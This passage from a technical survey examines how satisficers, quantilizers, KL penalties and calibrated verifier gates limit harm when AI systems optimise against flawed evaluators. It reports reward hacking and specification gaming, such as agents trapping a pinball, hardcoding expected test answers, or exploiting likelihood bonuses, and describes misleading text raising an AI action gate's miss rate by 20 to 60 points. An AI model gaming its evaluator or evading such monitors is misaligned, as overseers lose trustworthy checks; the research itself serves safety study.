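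After the trimming in step 1, no state outside the upward spike scores more than 1 − λ. A satisficer with a threshold above that can therefore accept only states inside the spike, which are all nearly worthless to people if the spike is narrow enough. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, this happens at any threshold above 0.95.

At a threshold of 0.9, the result depends on how the satisficer finds its options. Every passing state outside the spikes has a human value of at least 0.9, so the proxy is right about nearly all passing states. A satisficer that drew states at random would almost never land in a spike. But the tip of a spike also passes, so a search that could find it could stop there.

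The paper's example of a railway junction shows the same pattern with four states. An agent controls two switches, one for each of two approaching trains. People value the result at 0.9 if both trains go straight, at 0.7 or 0.4 if only one of them turns, and at 0 if both turn and crash. The agent's values are the same except that it gives the crash 1.0. The crash therefore passes every threshold that the agent can meet, and raising the threshold removes only other states. If the agent chose at random among the passing states, the probability of a crash would rise from 1/4 with no threshold to 1/3 at 0.7, 1/2 at 0.9 and 1 at 0.95.

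If a world has finitely many states and people regard none of them as perfect, a proxy that misjudges a single state can be catastrophic. For example, twenty on-off switches have 1,048,576 combinations of settings, and an agent that values all but one of those combinations correctly could still be catastrophic.

It is also not enough for the agent to care about everything that people care about. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If it weighs them differently from the owner, it may serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction entirely. A threshold on the agent's weighted total would not determine the mix of the two, as in Neth's example.

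These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but don't establish how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues call the function in their proof "not particularly natural" and expect most natural proxies that pass a strong test to be well aligned with people. Directed search makes this less reassuring to the extent that it can find the error. A search that relies on gradual improvement may well miss a narrow spike with flat ground around it, because nothing nearby indicates where the spike is.

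### The reply that a satisficer need not search against its evaluator

In the discussion about adversarial robustness, a commenter objects that an agent could search for many things besides errors in its own value function. For example, an agent that has learned to value diamonds might judge ordinary cases correctly but mistake certain fakes (the discussion calls them "Liemonds") for diamonds if it met them. During training, studying geology led to diamonds and inspecting its own value function for flaws did not, so the agent has learned to think about geology and has no particular reason to think about fakes.

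The commenter adds that such an agent can choose how it plans. People build on methods that have worked before, rather than considering every conceivable plan and adopting the one that impresses them most. They would also be wary of paying someone to write the most convincing-looking plan. An agent that knows its judgement is fallible could likewise avoid planning methods that tend to produce persuasive mistakes.

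The defender of the adversarial view answers that conditions will change after training. The value function will have errors that training never revealed, and a planner looking for ways to get diamonds may soon consider a new kind of fake diamond. Training may also fail to remove the habit of trying odd tricks. Suppose the agent finds a flaw about every 100 training steps, and correcting the value function takes 50 steps. The trick earns high scores until the correction arrives. After that it earns nothing, but the agent receives no penalty for having looked for it, and the next flaw rewards the habit again.

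The commenter replies that honest methods keep earning reward in the meantime, so the habit of trying tricks should lose influence. On this view, the agent could direct its search at the evaluator's flaws but won't necessarily do so. Neither side offers measurements, and the outcome seems to depend on how often tricks succeed and how quickly training corrects them.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Goodhart Game*, also doubts the comparison with an adversary. He notes that an attacker can exploit any classifier that makes mistakes. If one classifier is right 99% of the time and another, with unrelated errors, is right 99.9% of the time, the weaker one is wrong in about ten of every eleven cases where they disagree. An attacker who has the better classifier can search for those disagreements. But in ordinary circumstances, a chooser rarely faces options that someone has selected to deceive it.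 He proposes a test in which an AI system learns an unknown function from noisy examples, then either proposes an input or abstains for a score of 0. Since most inputs score below zero, the system should look for one that is very likely to be acceptable and abstain when in doubt.

Abstaining when in doubt requires a reliable estimate of doubt, and Arbital argues that a wide search would exploit errors in that estimate as well. In its example, designers tell an AI to learn human values from human brains, using a flawed definition of "value". At first the AI is unsure what the definition implies, so it listens to warnings. Later it scans a brain, settles every question that the definition leaves open, and wrongly concludes that people want heroin. It is no longer in doubt, so it does not abstain, and shouts of "stop!" do not change its estimate.

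*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) offers a way to judge when the reply holds. For an AI system that developers train or check with a second, "helper" system, it considers whether the main system has both the ability and the incentive to exploit the helper. A generator that only imitates people has little incentive, because it does not gain from a high score. The defender of the adversarial view accepts this exception for language models that only predict text, but the exception does not cover models that developers then train with a verifier's rewards.

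Whether a search is aimed at the evaluator can depend on the procedure. The programmer who needs a date function might request a hundred independent candidates and keep the first that passes her tests. The test results then don't influence what the model proposes, so the reply applies, unless earlier training has already taught the model to exploit tests. If she instead sends each failure back with the expected answer and asks for another attempt, the test results guide the search. The model may use them to fix its calendar arithmetic, or it may add the expected answers to the program one at a time.

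Even when nothing steers the search, honest passes have to be common enough relative to exploits. In the illustration with two ways to pass, keeping the false share below 5% requires x to be below h/19. That allows about one exploit in 190 proposals at the low threshold, but only one in 19,000 at the high threshold.

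## The view that safety comes from where the options are drawn

In that illustration, the false share depended on both the threshold and how often the generator proposed exploits. Some researchers therefore try to get safety from the base distribution. If harmful options are rare there, and the agent's rule can make any option at most, say, ten times as likely, harmful options stay fairly rare however highly the evaluator scores them.

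Jessica Taylor built the quantilizer on this idea as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. A quantilizer would approach the task as follows.

1. Its designers choose a base distribution, such as the actions a human trader might take, weighted by how likely the trader is to take them.
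2. The agent ranks these actions by estimated value.
3. It keeps the top fraction q, measured by base probability. (If several actions tie at the cut-off, it keeps just enough of their probability to reach q.)
4. It draws one of the remaining actions at random, in the proportions they had in the base distribution.

With q = 1 the agent copies the trader. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over everything the trader might conceivably do.

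### The bound and its proof

Write γ(a) for the base probability of option a and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer chooses it. Step 4 raises the probability of each fully kept option from γ(a) to γ(a)/q, and all other options end up with less than that, so Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every option. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative. Then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ γ(a) c(a) / q = E_γ[c] / q.

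A quantilizer that chooses from the top fraction q of the base distribution has an expected cost at most 1/q times that of drawing from the base distribution. The limit is 10 times for the top 10% and 100 times for the top 1%.

The proof assumes nothing about the cost except that it is never negative. The bound would therefore hold even if an adversary studied the evaluator, the ranking and the value of q, then assigned the costs to do the most damage. This means the bound covers systematic and exploitable errors, and nobody needs to know which options they affect.

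Conversely, any rule with this guarantee must give each option at most 1/q times its original probability. If a rule exceeded that cap for some option, an adversary could place all the harm on that option and break the bound. A quantilizer gets the highest average estimate possible under the cap by giving the options with the highest estimates as much probability as the cap allows.

MIRI also uses the cap to answer an old objection to satisficing, that a satisficer might build a maximiser because a maximiser would easily meet the satisficer's threshold. A quantilizer is unlikely to build one if doing so is rare in the base distribution. If people would build a maximiser in one case in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so in at most one case in 10,000.

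### The best response to an adversary

In 2016 Taylor derived the same rule from different assumptions, which also give a way to choose q. She assumed that the estimate is wrong by at most k on average over the base distribution, and that an adversary arranges the errors within this limit. The agent maximizes the true value it can guarantee.

Suppose option a originally had probability γ(a), and the agent makes it r times as likely. If the adversary puts all the allowed error on a, it can make a's true value k/γ(a) lower than its estimate. The agent chooses a with probability rγ(a), so it loses rk on average. The adversary therefore does best by attacking the option with the largest r. For any given cap on r, a quantilizer gets the highest average estimate. The agent's best response is therefore a quantilizer for some q, which guarantees an average true value of E_Q[U] − k/q.

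If estimates are uniform between 0 and 1 in the base distribution, the top fraction q has an average estimate of 1 − q/2. The guarantee 1 − q/2 − k/q is then highest at q = √(2k). An average error of 0.005 justifies taking the top 10%, with a guaranteed average of 0.90. The average error must be a hundred times smaller to justify taking only the top 1%. If k exceeds 0.5 and doing nothing is worth zero, Taylor's agent does nothing, because the guarantee is negative even at q = 1. Gillen's soft optimisation, described earlier, builds on this result.

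The agent needs the random draw only because the errors may be arranged to exploit it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, compare this with Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is fast on average but slow for a few input orders. Shuffling the input first gains nothing if the order is already random, but it protects against someone who deliberately supplies a slow order.

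Everitt and colleagues' own agent explores every state of its environment, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the observed reward is corrupt in some states, such as a shower where a robot's reward signal is too high. If at most 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the best δ is about 0.97. They assume that high rewards are common enough for at least 3.2% of states to pass this threshold, so at most 3.2% of the passing states can be corrupt. The average true reward is then at least 0.97 × 0.97, about 0.06 below the maximum. Under the same conditions, an agent that takes the highest observed reward can end up with almost no true reward.

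### A satisficer that samples blindly

As noted earlier, a satisficer that draws independently from the base distribution until an option reaches a fixed threshold chooses in the same way as a quantilizer. If P(pass) is the probability that a single draw passes, the probability of accepting a particular passing option a is

γ(a) × [1 + (1 − P(pass)) + (1 − P(pass))² + …] = γ(a) / P(pass).

So q equals the pass rate. Some options in the base distribution are bad, and the share of bad ones among those the satisficer accepts is

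P(bad | pass) = P(bad and pass) / P(pass) ≤ P(bad) / P(pass).

Suppose one option in 1,000 is bad. If 10% of options pass, at most 1% of the accepted options are bad. If only 0.1% pass, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. A stricter threshold weakens the guarantee because the satisficer has to examine more options before it accepts one. At a pass rate of 10%, it examines ten options on average, and the expected number of bad ones among them is 0.01, so its chance of accepting a bad one is at most 1%.

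The two sides of the inequality are equal exactly when every bad option passes, as in the illustration with honest passes and exploits, where the exploits passed at any threshold. With random errors, the bound is far too pessimistic. In the normal-noise example from the start, 7.9% of options reach the threshold of 2, and 2.3% of all options have a true value below −2. The bound on the share of accepted options that are this bad is therefore 29%, while the actual share is about three in a million.

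The bound also depends on what counts as "bad". In the arithmetic example, four in five generated answers were wrong, and 24% of all answers passed. If every wrong answer counts as bad, the bound is 333%, although only one in six accepted answers was wrong. The bound is useful against rare disasters, but for ordinary mistakes, which may make up most of the base distribution, the chooser has to know how often the evaluator passes them.

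A maximiser that looks at only a few options also limits how much more likely any option can become. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the distribution for best-of-n, a method that draws n options and takes the one with the highest score. An option that scores better than a fraction u of the base distribution becomes n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, which is never more than n. Best-of-10 therefore has the same cap as a threshold that 10% of options pass.

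A different limit applies if the chooser knows ε, the root-mean-square error over the base distribution. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error among the selected options is at most ε√n for best-of-n and ε/√P(pass) for a blind satisficer. With ε = 0.05 and a pass rate of 1%, the satisficer's limit is 0.5. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a result showing that best-of-n can do as badly as the ε√n bound allows, up to logarithmic factors. The output of best-of-n still beats a single random draw with probability n/(n + 1) when both are judged by the flawed scores.

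### Errors in both directions

Taylor's bound covers only non-negative costs. In *When to use quantilization* (2019), Ryan Carey considers options that may also be better than their estimates. He assumes that designers sometimes omit a kind of failure from the reward, but not the mistakes they often make themselves. Whatever the estimate omits therefore costs at most k on average over the base distribution. The best strategy in the worst case then depends on which errors are possible.

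- If no option can be much better than its estimate, quantilizing gives the best guarantee.
- If no option can be worse than its estimate by more than c, the best guarantee comes from either maximising or copying the base distribution. The maximiser's true value is at most c below the highest estimate.
- If neither kind of error has a limit, only copying the base distribution gives any guarantee.

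The last case is a problem because gains and losses can cancel in the base distribution. Suppose one option in 100 is worth 1,000 less than its estimate, another one in 100 is worth 1,000 more, and the remaining estimates are exact. The average error is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may keep only the overrated options, and its choice is then worth 1,000 less than estimated. MIRI mentions the same weakness, which can arise because ordinary human actions may have very good or very bad distant effects.

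Carey thinks the case that favours quantilizing may fit some tasks, provided that doing somewhat better than a person is enough, everything important appears in either the reward or the demonstrations, and the agent does not make large, unnoticed benefits rarer. He warns against the common practice of maximising a weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations, because such an agent usually settles on a single action, so an adversary knows where to place the loss.

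Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the method in three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. A car had to reach a finishing line but earned reward for being far to the right, and the agent that maximised reward parked on the right-hand hill. A hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and the maximiser fell over. A pinball player could score without limit by trapping the ball between two bumpers, and the maximiser did so. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in every task.

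The quantilizers compared less well with an agent that imitated the recorded human play. Only the hopping robot with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than it. One of those tasks was pinball, the only one of the three where Taylor's guarantee applied. Carey notes that the guarantee covers an exact quantilizer, whereas his agents learned an approximation from a limited number of recordings.

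### How safe the base distribution has to be

A cap on the increase in probability helps only if the harm was already rare. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a small example with five outputs and two flawed evaluators.

| Output | Base probability | True value | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
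| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The base distribution has an average true value of 0.31. Evaluator A overrates only the two rarest outputs. A blind satisficer that uses A with a threshold of 0.80 accepts 20% of draws, and their average true value is 0.79. The average falls to 0.36 at a threshold of 0.92 and to 0.10 at 1.00. Evaluator B overrates the most common output. With B, the average falls to 0.22 at a threshold of 0.85 and to zero at 0.90, even though no output is more than twice as likely as in the base distribution.

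Designers can test a base distribution by drawing options from it and checking for bad ones. After 3,000 draws without a bad option, they can be 95% confident that P(bad) is below 0.1%. If 10% of options pass the acceptability test, that bound guarantees that at most 1% of those that pass are bad. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the same guarantee requires about 300,000 draws without a bad option, and someone has to be able to recognise any bad option that is drawn.

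If designers cannot be sure that any one source is safe, they may be able to combine several. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) begins with a rule that takes the median of the probabilities the models give each possible output, then rescales these medians to add up to one. If a majority of the models are safe, the probability of an unsafe output is at most the sum of the safe models' probabilities of producing one, divided by those models' overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives each output.

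For example, suppose two of three models are safe, each produces an unsafe output once in 1,000 times, and their overlap is 0.5. The combined risk is then at most 0.002/0.5 = 0.4%, whatever the third model does. Like Taylor's bound, this holds whichever outputs turn out to be unsafe. Nobody knows how to sample from the median efficiently, so the paper develops a practical algorithm that sometimes returns no answer.

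### Risk over many decisions

The guarantee applies to a single choice. A satisficer that accepts a bad option 1% of the time, independently at each decision, has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of accepting at least one in 100 decisions. Keeping this chance below 5% requires a risk of at most about 0.05% per decision. If one option in 1,000 is bad, no threshold can guarantee a risk that low, because even 100 draws straight from the base distribution include a bad option almost 10% of the time.

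If the harm from separate decisions adds up, the factor of 1/q still applies to the total. But harm can also come from how the decisions combine. Taylor imagines an AI system that buys or sells one share every minute, with a fair coin as the base distribution. Another computer records each trade as a one or a zero and, after a million minutes, runs the record as a program. The system could choose trades that spell out the code of a dangerous AI. Each trade would be at most twice as likely as under the base distribution, but the complete sequence would be 2^1,000,000 times as likely.

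An agent can avoid this by quantilizing over whole sequences of trades, so that no sequence becomes more than 1/q times as likely. With q = 0.1, however, the agent has only 3.3 bits of selection across all million trades and may do little better than the coin.

### When the generator changes

Blind sampling becomes impractical when good options are very rare. At a pass rate of one in a billion, the satisficer would need a billion draws on average. LessWrong's entry *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design, and a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter describes training one as an open problem. These assessments are too pessimistic for moderate pass rates, since a programmer who requests a hundred independent date functions and takes the first that passes has built a quantilizer. But developers who want more than that will usually search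 or train, and both change the distribution of proposals.

A commenter on *When to use quantilization* considers teachers whose pay depends on their pupils' test scores, and suggests paying a fixed bonus for scores above a cut-off so that good teachers who care about real learning can pass without teaching to the test. Carey replies that the guarantee applies when a school picks a teacher at random from those above the cut-off and the pool contains a fixed amount of counterfeit performance. Once teachers respond to the rule, they might all exploit the test as far as they can, and nothing then limits the amount of counterfeit performance.

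Developers who train language models often try to keep the model close to its original distribution. They subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained distribution P and the original P₀:

KL(P ‖ P₀) = Σ P(a) log [P(a) / P₀(a)].

The KL divergence is the logarithm of the factor by which an option's probability increases, averaged over the options that the trained model chooses. A quantilizer limits the largest such factor, which is a stronger condition. If no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely, the KL divergence is at most log(1/q), but a small KL divergence still allows a few options to become far more likely.

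A blind satisficer with a pass rate of 10% has a KL divergence of log 10 ≈ 2.3 from the base distribution. If an option has a base probability of one in a million, the satisficer chooses it at most once in 100,000 decisions. Another policy with the same KL divergence could choose that option 20% of the time.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that an average limit, such as a limit on KL divergence, can fail badly when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the error is independent of true value and exceeds t with probability t⁻³. The original policy then produces an error above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces such errors 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average score by more than 10 at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 outputs, the score rises by as much, but the KL divergence is only about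 0.0003. Making the errors still larger and rarer can keep this gain while reducing the divergence to practically zero, and the true value of the outputs barely changes.

A cap on how much more likely any output can become blocks this trick. If the cap is a factor of ten, errors above 1,000 occur at most once in 100 million outputs and add almost nothing to the average score. The trick also fails when errors are normally distributed, because larger errors become rare so quickly that pursuing them makes the KL divergence grow.

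*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that such policies exist but does not claim that training usually finds them. Its tests suggest that the scores of two open-source reward models have light tails. A search for high-scoring text found sequences so improbable that producing the best one 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13, and doing so would raise average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a small part of possible sequences, so it does not rule out larger errors elsewhere.

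Limits on the size of the error remove the heavy tail altogether. Wahi considers errors that all lie in an interval of width M and shows that the average error under the new policy differs from the original average by at most

M × √(KL / 2).

The change in the average is at most M times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to the same set of outputs. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(KL/2). With M = 1 and a KL divergence of 0.02, the average error can grow by at most 0.1. At a divergence of 2, the bound is M, which is uninformative because the average can never change by more than M.

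The inequality doesn't depend on how rare the errors are. If one option in 1,000 has an error of 1 and the rest have none, a tenfold cap keeps the average error at or below 0.01, even though the KL divergence can be as high as 2.3. A smaller divergence also doesn't always mean a smaller error. In one of Wahi's examples, three outputs are equally likely and the evaluator overrates only the second. A policy with a divergence of 0.28 makes that output less likely, while one with a divergence of 0.013 makes it more likely and so has the larger average error.

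If scores are bounded, a KL penalty can cap how much more likely any option becomes, as a quantilizer does. With penalty weight β, the policy that maximises penalised reward makes P(a) proportional to P₀(a) × exp(U(a)/β). *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that, for rewards in general, the only limit on the factor by which an option's probability can grow is 1/P₀(a), which is useless for rare options. But if scores run from 0 to 1, no option becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely, which is about 7 times for β = 0.5 and about 22,000 times for β = 0.1.

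*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) derives a limit for methods that adjust the model's choice at every token (roughly, every word). This limit grows exponentially with the length of the response, so it can be extremely high for a long answer, much as in Taylor's sequence of trades.

With an evaluator that only accepts or rejects, the best penalised policy raises the probability of every passing option by the same factor, which is always below 1/P(pass). It therefore has at least as good a guarantee as the blind satisficer. But this is true only of the exact optimum, and other policies can come close to it in penalised reward. With a pass rate of 10% and β = 0.01, the optimum gets a penalised reward of about 0.98, while a policy that always produces the same one-in-a-million exploit gets 0.86. A training run that found the exploit early and stopped there would lose little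 penalised reward.

*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tests a more direct way of keeping outputs ordinary, which is to give the model a bonus for responses whose likelihood under the original model lies within a chosen range. Removing the lower limit, so that very unlikely responses could also earn the bonus, raised the score for satisfying the instructions' checkable constraints from about 22 to 43 but lowered response quality from 3.98 to 2.16. Removing the upper limit also lowered quality, to 3.51, as responses became longer and more predictable. Likelihood was now part of the score, so without an upper limit the model could exploit it too. Of these variants, only the one with both limits improved on the original model in both scores.

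## The view that the acceptance test must be made valid under adaptive search

Keeping the generator close to a base distribution also limits how much its proposals can improve. Another approach leaves the search unrestricted and changes the acceptance test so that false acceptances stay below a known limit, whatever the generator learns during the search.

### A margin for the largest error

The simplest such test has a safety margin. Suppose that no option's estimate exceeds its true value by more than m. A satisficer that needs a true value of at least t can then accept only estimates of t + m or more, because

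V = U − (U − V) ≥ (t + m) − m = t.

If a cable must hold 1,000 kg and the testing machine never reads more than 50 kg too high, any cable with a reading of at least 1,050 kg is strong enough. This is true however many cables the buyer tries, and even if the manufacturer has studied the machine.

A limit on the average error gives no such guarantee. If readings are 50 kg too high on average across 1,000 cables, the whole error could come from a single cable, and a manufacturer who knows what caused it can make every cable the same way.

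The margin makes the satisficer reject some good options. If errors can reach m in either direction, it may reject options with true values of almost t + 2m. The margin must also cover the worst error anywhere, which may be impossible. The proxy that Cross and colleagues construct is accurate almost everywhere, but it gives the highest score, 1, to a state worth 0. So m = 1, and no score can reach t + m for any t above 0. A verifier that only accepts or rejects has the same problem, because the satisficer can't require a score higher than "accept".

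Normally distributed errors have no upper bound. A margin of two standard deviations covers the error in all but 2.3% of options, but among 100 options with independent errors, there is a 90% chance that at least one error exceeds the margin.

In *robust satisficing*, the chooser fixes the acceptable value t and looks for the option that would stay acceptable under the largest error, measured relative to the typical size of that option's errors, s. If the option's estimated value is U, its robustness is (U − t)/s. Suppose an action must be worth at least $8. One action has an estimate of $12 with errors of around $2, so its robustness is 2. Another has an estimate of $60 with errors of around $100, so its robustness is 0.52. A robust satisficer therefore takes the $12 action, although a maximiser would take the $60 one.

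If s is the same for every option, however, the most robust option is the one with the highest estimate, and the robust satisficer behaves like a maximiser. It is protected by knowing which estimates are unreliable, so a search can defeat it by finding options for which s is too low.

### Why reuse breaks an ordinary test

A test's error rate usually refers to a single use. Suppose a verifier passes a wrong answer with a probability of 1/4. If the generator proposes three wrong answers and the verifier errs independently on each, the probability of at least one false acceptance is

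1 − (3/4)³ = 37/64 ≈ 58%.

A satisficer that keeps sampling until an option passes faces a cumulative risk of accepting a bad one, even if the generator learns nothing. This risk limits how much resampling can help.

Checking the same answer several times can make false acceptance less likely. Suppose a verifier has a 25% chance of passing a wrong answer on each check. If it checks that answer three times with fresh randomness and the satisficer requires at least two passes, the chance of a false acceptance falls to 10/64, or about 16%. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) considers a verifier that passes each wrong answer at most one time in three and each right answer at least two times in three. The majority verdict of N independent checks then has at most an e^(−N/18) chance of being wrong, so 83 checks bring that chance below 1%.

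Repeating the test only removes random error. A program that passes a fixed test suite by storing the answers will pass it every time. Lu adds that repeated calls to a language model judge do not qualify if their errors are correlated.

A chooser can instead divide the total risk they tolerate among the proposals. If the search makes at most 50 proposals and the chooser tolerates a 10% risk of accepting a wrong one, each wrong proposal can be allowed at most a 0.2% chance of passing, since 50 × 0.2% = 10%. This bound holds even if the errors are dependent. But it is hard to establish that the chance stays within 0.2%. After dozens of verdicts, the generator may have adapted to what passes, so a wrong proposal in round 40 could be far more likely to pass than one in round 1.

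### Stopping a search with a known error rate

*Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) deals with adaptive search by comparing each proposal with wrong proposals from the same round of earlier searches, when the generator had adapted for just as long. A verifier that is easy to run scores every proposal. A more demanding check, the oracle, determines which proposals are right, but it is not available during a new search. The comparison is meant to keep the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accepted proposals that the oracle would reject, at or below a chosen level α.

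1. Developers record complete past runs of the search and use the oracle to label every proposal in them as right or wrong.
2. In each round of a new run, the procedure looks at the verifier's latest score, and possibly a few earlier ones. It estimates the likelihood ratio L, which is how much more common such scores are among right proposals than among wrong ones in that round.
3. It turns L into an *e-value*, a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the proposal is wrong. If N past runs had wrong proposals in this round, with estimated ratios L₁ to L_N, the e-value is E = (N + 1) × L / (L + L₁ + … + L_N).
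4. It divides the error budget among the rounds, using weights γ that add up to 1. It then accepts the largest set of k proposals whose e-values are all at least 1/(αγk).
5. It stops once it has accepted as many proposals as the user wants, or when the rounds run out.

The e-value is the payoff from a bet. Suppose 99 past runs had wrong proposals in this round, their ratios add up to 75, and the new proposal has a ratio of 25. A bettor sees all 100 sets of scores without knowing which is new and divides one dollar among them in proportion to their ratios. The bet pays 100 times the amount placed on the new set, which is 100 × 25/100 = 25. If the new proposal is wrong, its scores come from the same distribution as the others, so no strategy can pick out the new set better than chance, and the average payoff is at most 1. Poor estimates of the ratios make right proposals harder to recognise,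 but they do not affect this limit.

The rule in step 4 controls the error by limiting how much each round can add to the expected false share. Each wrong proposal in an accepted set of k adds 1/k to the false share. It can be in the set only if E ≥ 1/(αγk), which means 1/k ≤ αγE. Since E averages at most 1 for wrong proposals, each round adds at most αγ to the expected false share, and all the rounds together add at most α. The argument does not require the rounds to be independent, so the generator can use all the verifier's feedback so far.

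The number of labelled runs limits how strong the evidence can be, because E cannot exceed N + 1. In a simulation by Hegazy and colleagues, 50 rounds share the budget equally, so with α = 10% a single proposal needs an e-value of 500. The 100 runs used to compute e-values allow at most 101, so the basic procedure would almost never accept anything.

To make it usable, they multiply the weights by a factor λ and use a second set of labelled runs to find the largest λ that keeps the false share within the target. The false share does not always rise with λ, because a more lenient rule may stop at a correct proposal before the search reaches a wrong one. Their method therefore considers every way the new run's error could depend on λ and uses only values that would be safe in all of them. If no value qualifies, it accepts nothing.

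The simulated generator moves around a plane towards high scores, while the verifier's highest scores gradually shift from the correct location to a neighbouring one. With 500 calibration runs and a 10% target, the average false share was 8.2%.

Their more realistic test concerns protein design. A generator must build a supporting structure, the scaffold, around a fixed functional part, the motif. In each of 30 rounds, it proposes eight structures. Another model generates eight amino-acid sequences for each structure, and ESMFold, a fast structure predictor, estimates how each sequence would fold. The verifier scores all 64 results. In the next round, four of the eight structures start from a half-finished version of the previous winner, so the verifier's scores influence which structures are proposed next.

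The oracle is AlphaFold 3, a structure predictor that takes more computation to run. A winning design counts as right if AlphaFold 3 puts the motif within 0.75 ångströms of its prescribed shape and the scaffold within 1.5 ångströms of the proposed one, with high confidence in both the overall fold and the local structure. Hegazy and colleagues ran 300 searches with each of two generators. They treated each search in turn as new, using 199 of the others to compute e-values and 100 for calibration. They set targets for the false share from 5% to 20% and stopped the procedure after one, five or ten accepted designs. Higher targets produced more designs and a larger false share. Requiring more accepted designs before stopping hardly changed the false share.

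The labels are AlphaFold 3 predictions and required 9,000 evaluations for each generator. A low false share therefore means agreement with AlphaFold 3, and laboratory tests could still reject some of the designs. The 300 searches covered only ten motif tasks, each with 30 combinations of scaffold lengths, so the past runs for every "new" search included 29 on the same task. This makes the test easier than designing around an unfamiliar motif.

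A user who sees only successful runs could also misread the guarantee, because a run that accepts nothing counts as having no false acceptances. If the target is a false acceptance in at most 10% of all runs, and only one run in five returns a design, up to half of the returned designs could be wrong.

### When new runs differ from past ones

The guarantee holds however the generator adapts within a run, but only if the new run comes from the same distribution as the past ones. Hegazy and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Suppose an exploit appeared in 1% of the labelled runs, and developers then train the generator on the verifier's scores until it uses the exploit in half of its runs. The old labels now provide little evidence about the new generator, and the guarantee no longer applies. Developers would have to label new runs after each change. Fuzzing the verifier (searching it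 for false acceptances) and occasionally checking against ground truth during training may reveal some exploits earlier.

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) calculates what happens when an adversary appears only after calibration. He studies AI agents that can send emails or transfer money. Before each action takes effect, a gate uses a language model to judge whether it violates a policy. If an episode has up to H actions and the tolerated risk per episode is δ, the designer calibrates the gate on known violations so that it falsely accepts each new one with probability at most δ/H. The chance of an unsafe episode is then at most δ, provided that the new violations resemble those used for calibration.

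The adversary can change the text that the judge reads without changing the action itself. If such changes can raise the miss rate by at most η at any threshold, the bound becomes

δ + Hη.

With ten actions and a tolerated risk of 5%, the gate may miss 0.5% of violations. If the adversary can add 0.2 percentage points to the miss rate, the bound rises to 7%, and the designer can restore it to 5% by calibrating for a miss rate of 0.3%. If the adversary can add a full percentage point, the bound rises to 15%, and stricter calibration cannot restore it because the required miss rate would be negative. Like the safety margin for estimates, this correction depends on a limit that someone has verified for every case.

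In Ray's tests, adding one short misleading text raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of eleven judges. The tests used one fixed threshold, so the increase could be smaller at the stricter thresholds that calibration would choose, but it would have to be far smaller to fit within a budget of 0.5%.

In the protein search, the generator had already searched against the verifier in past runs, so its exploits could show up in the labelled data used for calibration. Ray's labelled calibration examples, by contrast, contain no attacks, so they provide no information about how the judge performs under attack.

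Even without an adversary, strict calibration can block most legitimate actions. The standard rule assumes the next violation will be missed, so with n labelled violations it cannot certify a miss rate below 1/(n + 1). A target of 5% therefore needs at least 19 violations. Ray had 35 but calibrated on only half of them at a time, which was too few, so all 23 judges had to block everything at that target. At 10%, one of the better judges missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests.

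Ray ran an agent with the gate in place for 949 episodes. A strict gate cut the attack success rate from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. A gate that blocked only 12% of actions left the attack success rate at 3.2%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

Blocking can also change what the agent does next. In a paired comparison of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict gate, but five succeeded only with it. A designer who estimates false acceptances from recordings made without the gate would miss those five.

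### Adding verifiers

A satisficer can also require an option to pass several verifiers. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) describes the effect with the odds form of Bayes' rule. Each verifier that an answer passes multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by the verifier's likelihood ratio, which is the share of correct answers it passes divided by the share of wrong answers it passes. This assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent of one another, given whether the answer is correct.

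Suppose 1% of answers are right, so the odds are 1 to 99, and two verifiers each pass 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Each verifier's pass has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it multiplies the odds by 9 if the verifiers err independently. The odds for an answer that passes both are then 81 to 99, and about 45% of such answers are right. If the second verifier always gives the same result as the first, the odds are only 9 to 99, and about 8% of passing answers are right.

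With five independent verifiers of this kind, more than 99% of passing answers are right. The search takes longer, though, because the five together reject 41% of right answers. Only about one proposal in 169 passes all five, so the satisficer has to check about 169 proposals, on average, to find one it accepts.

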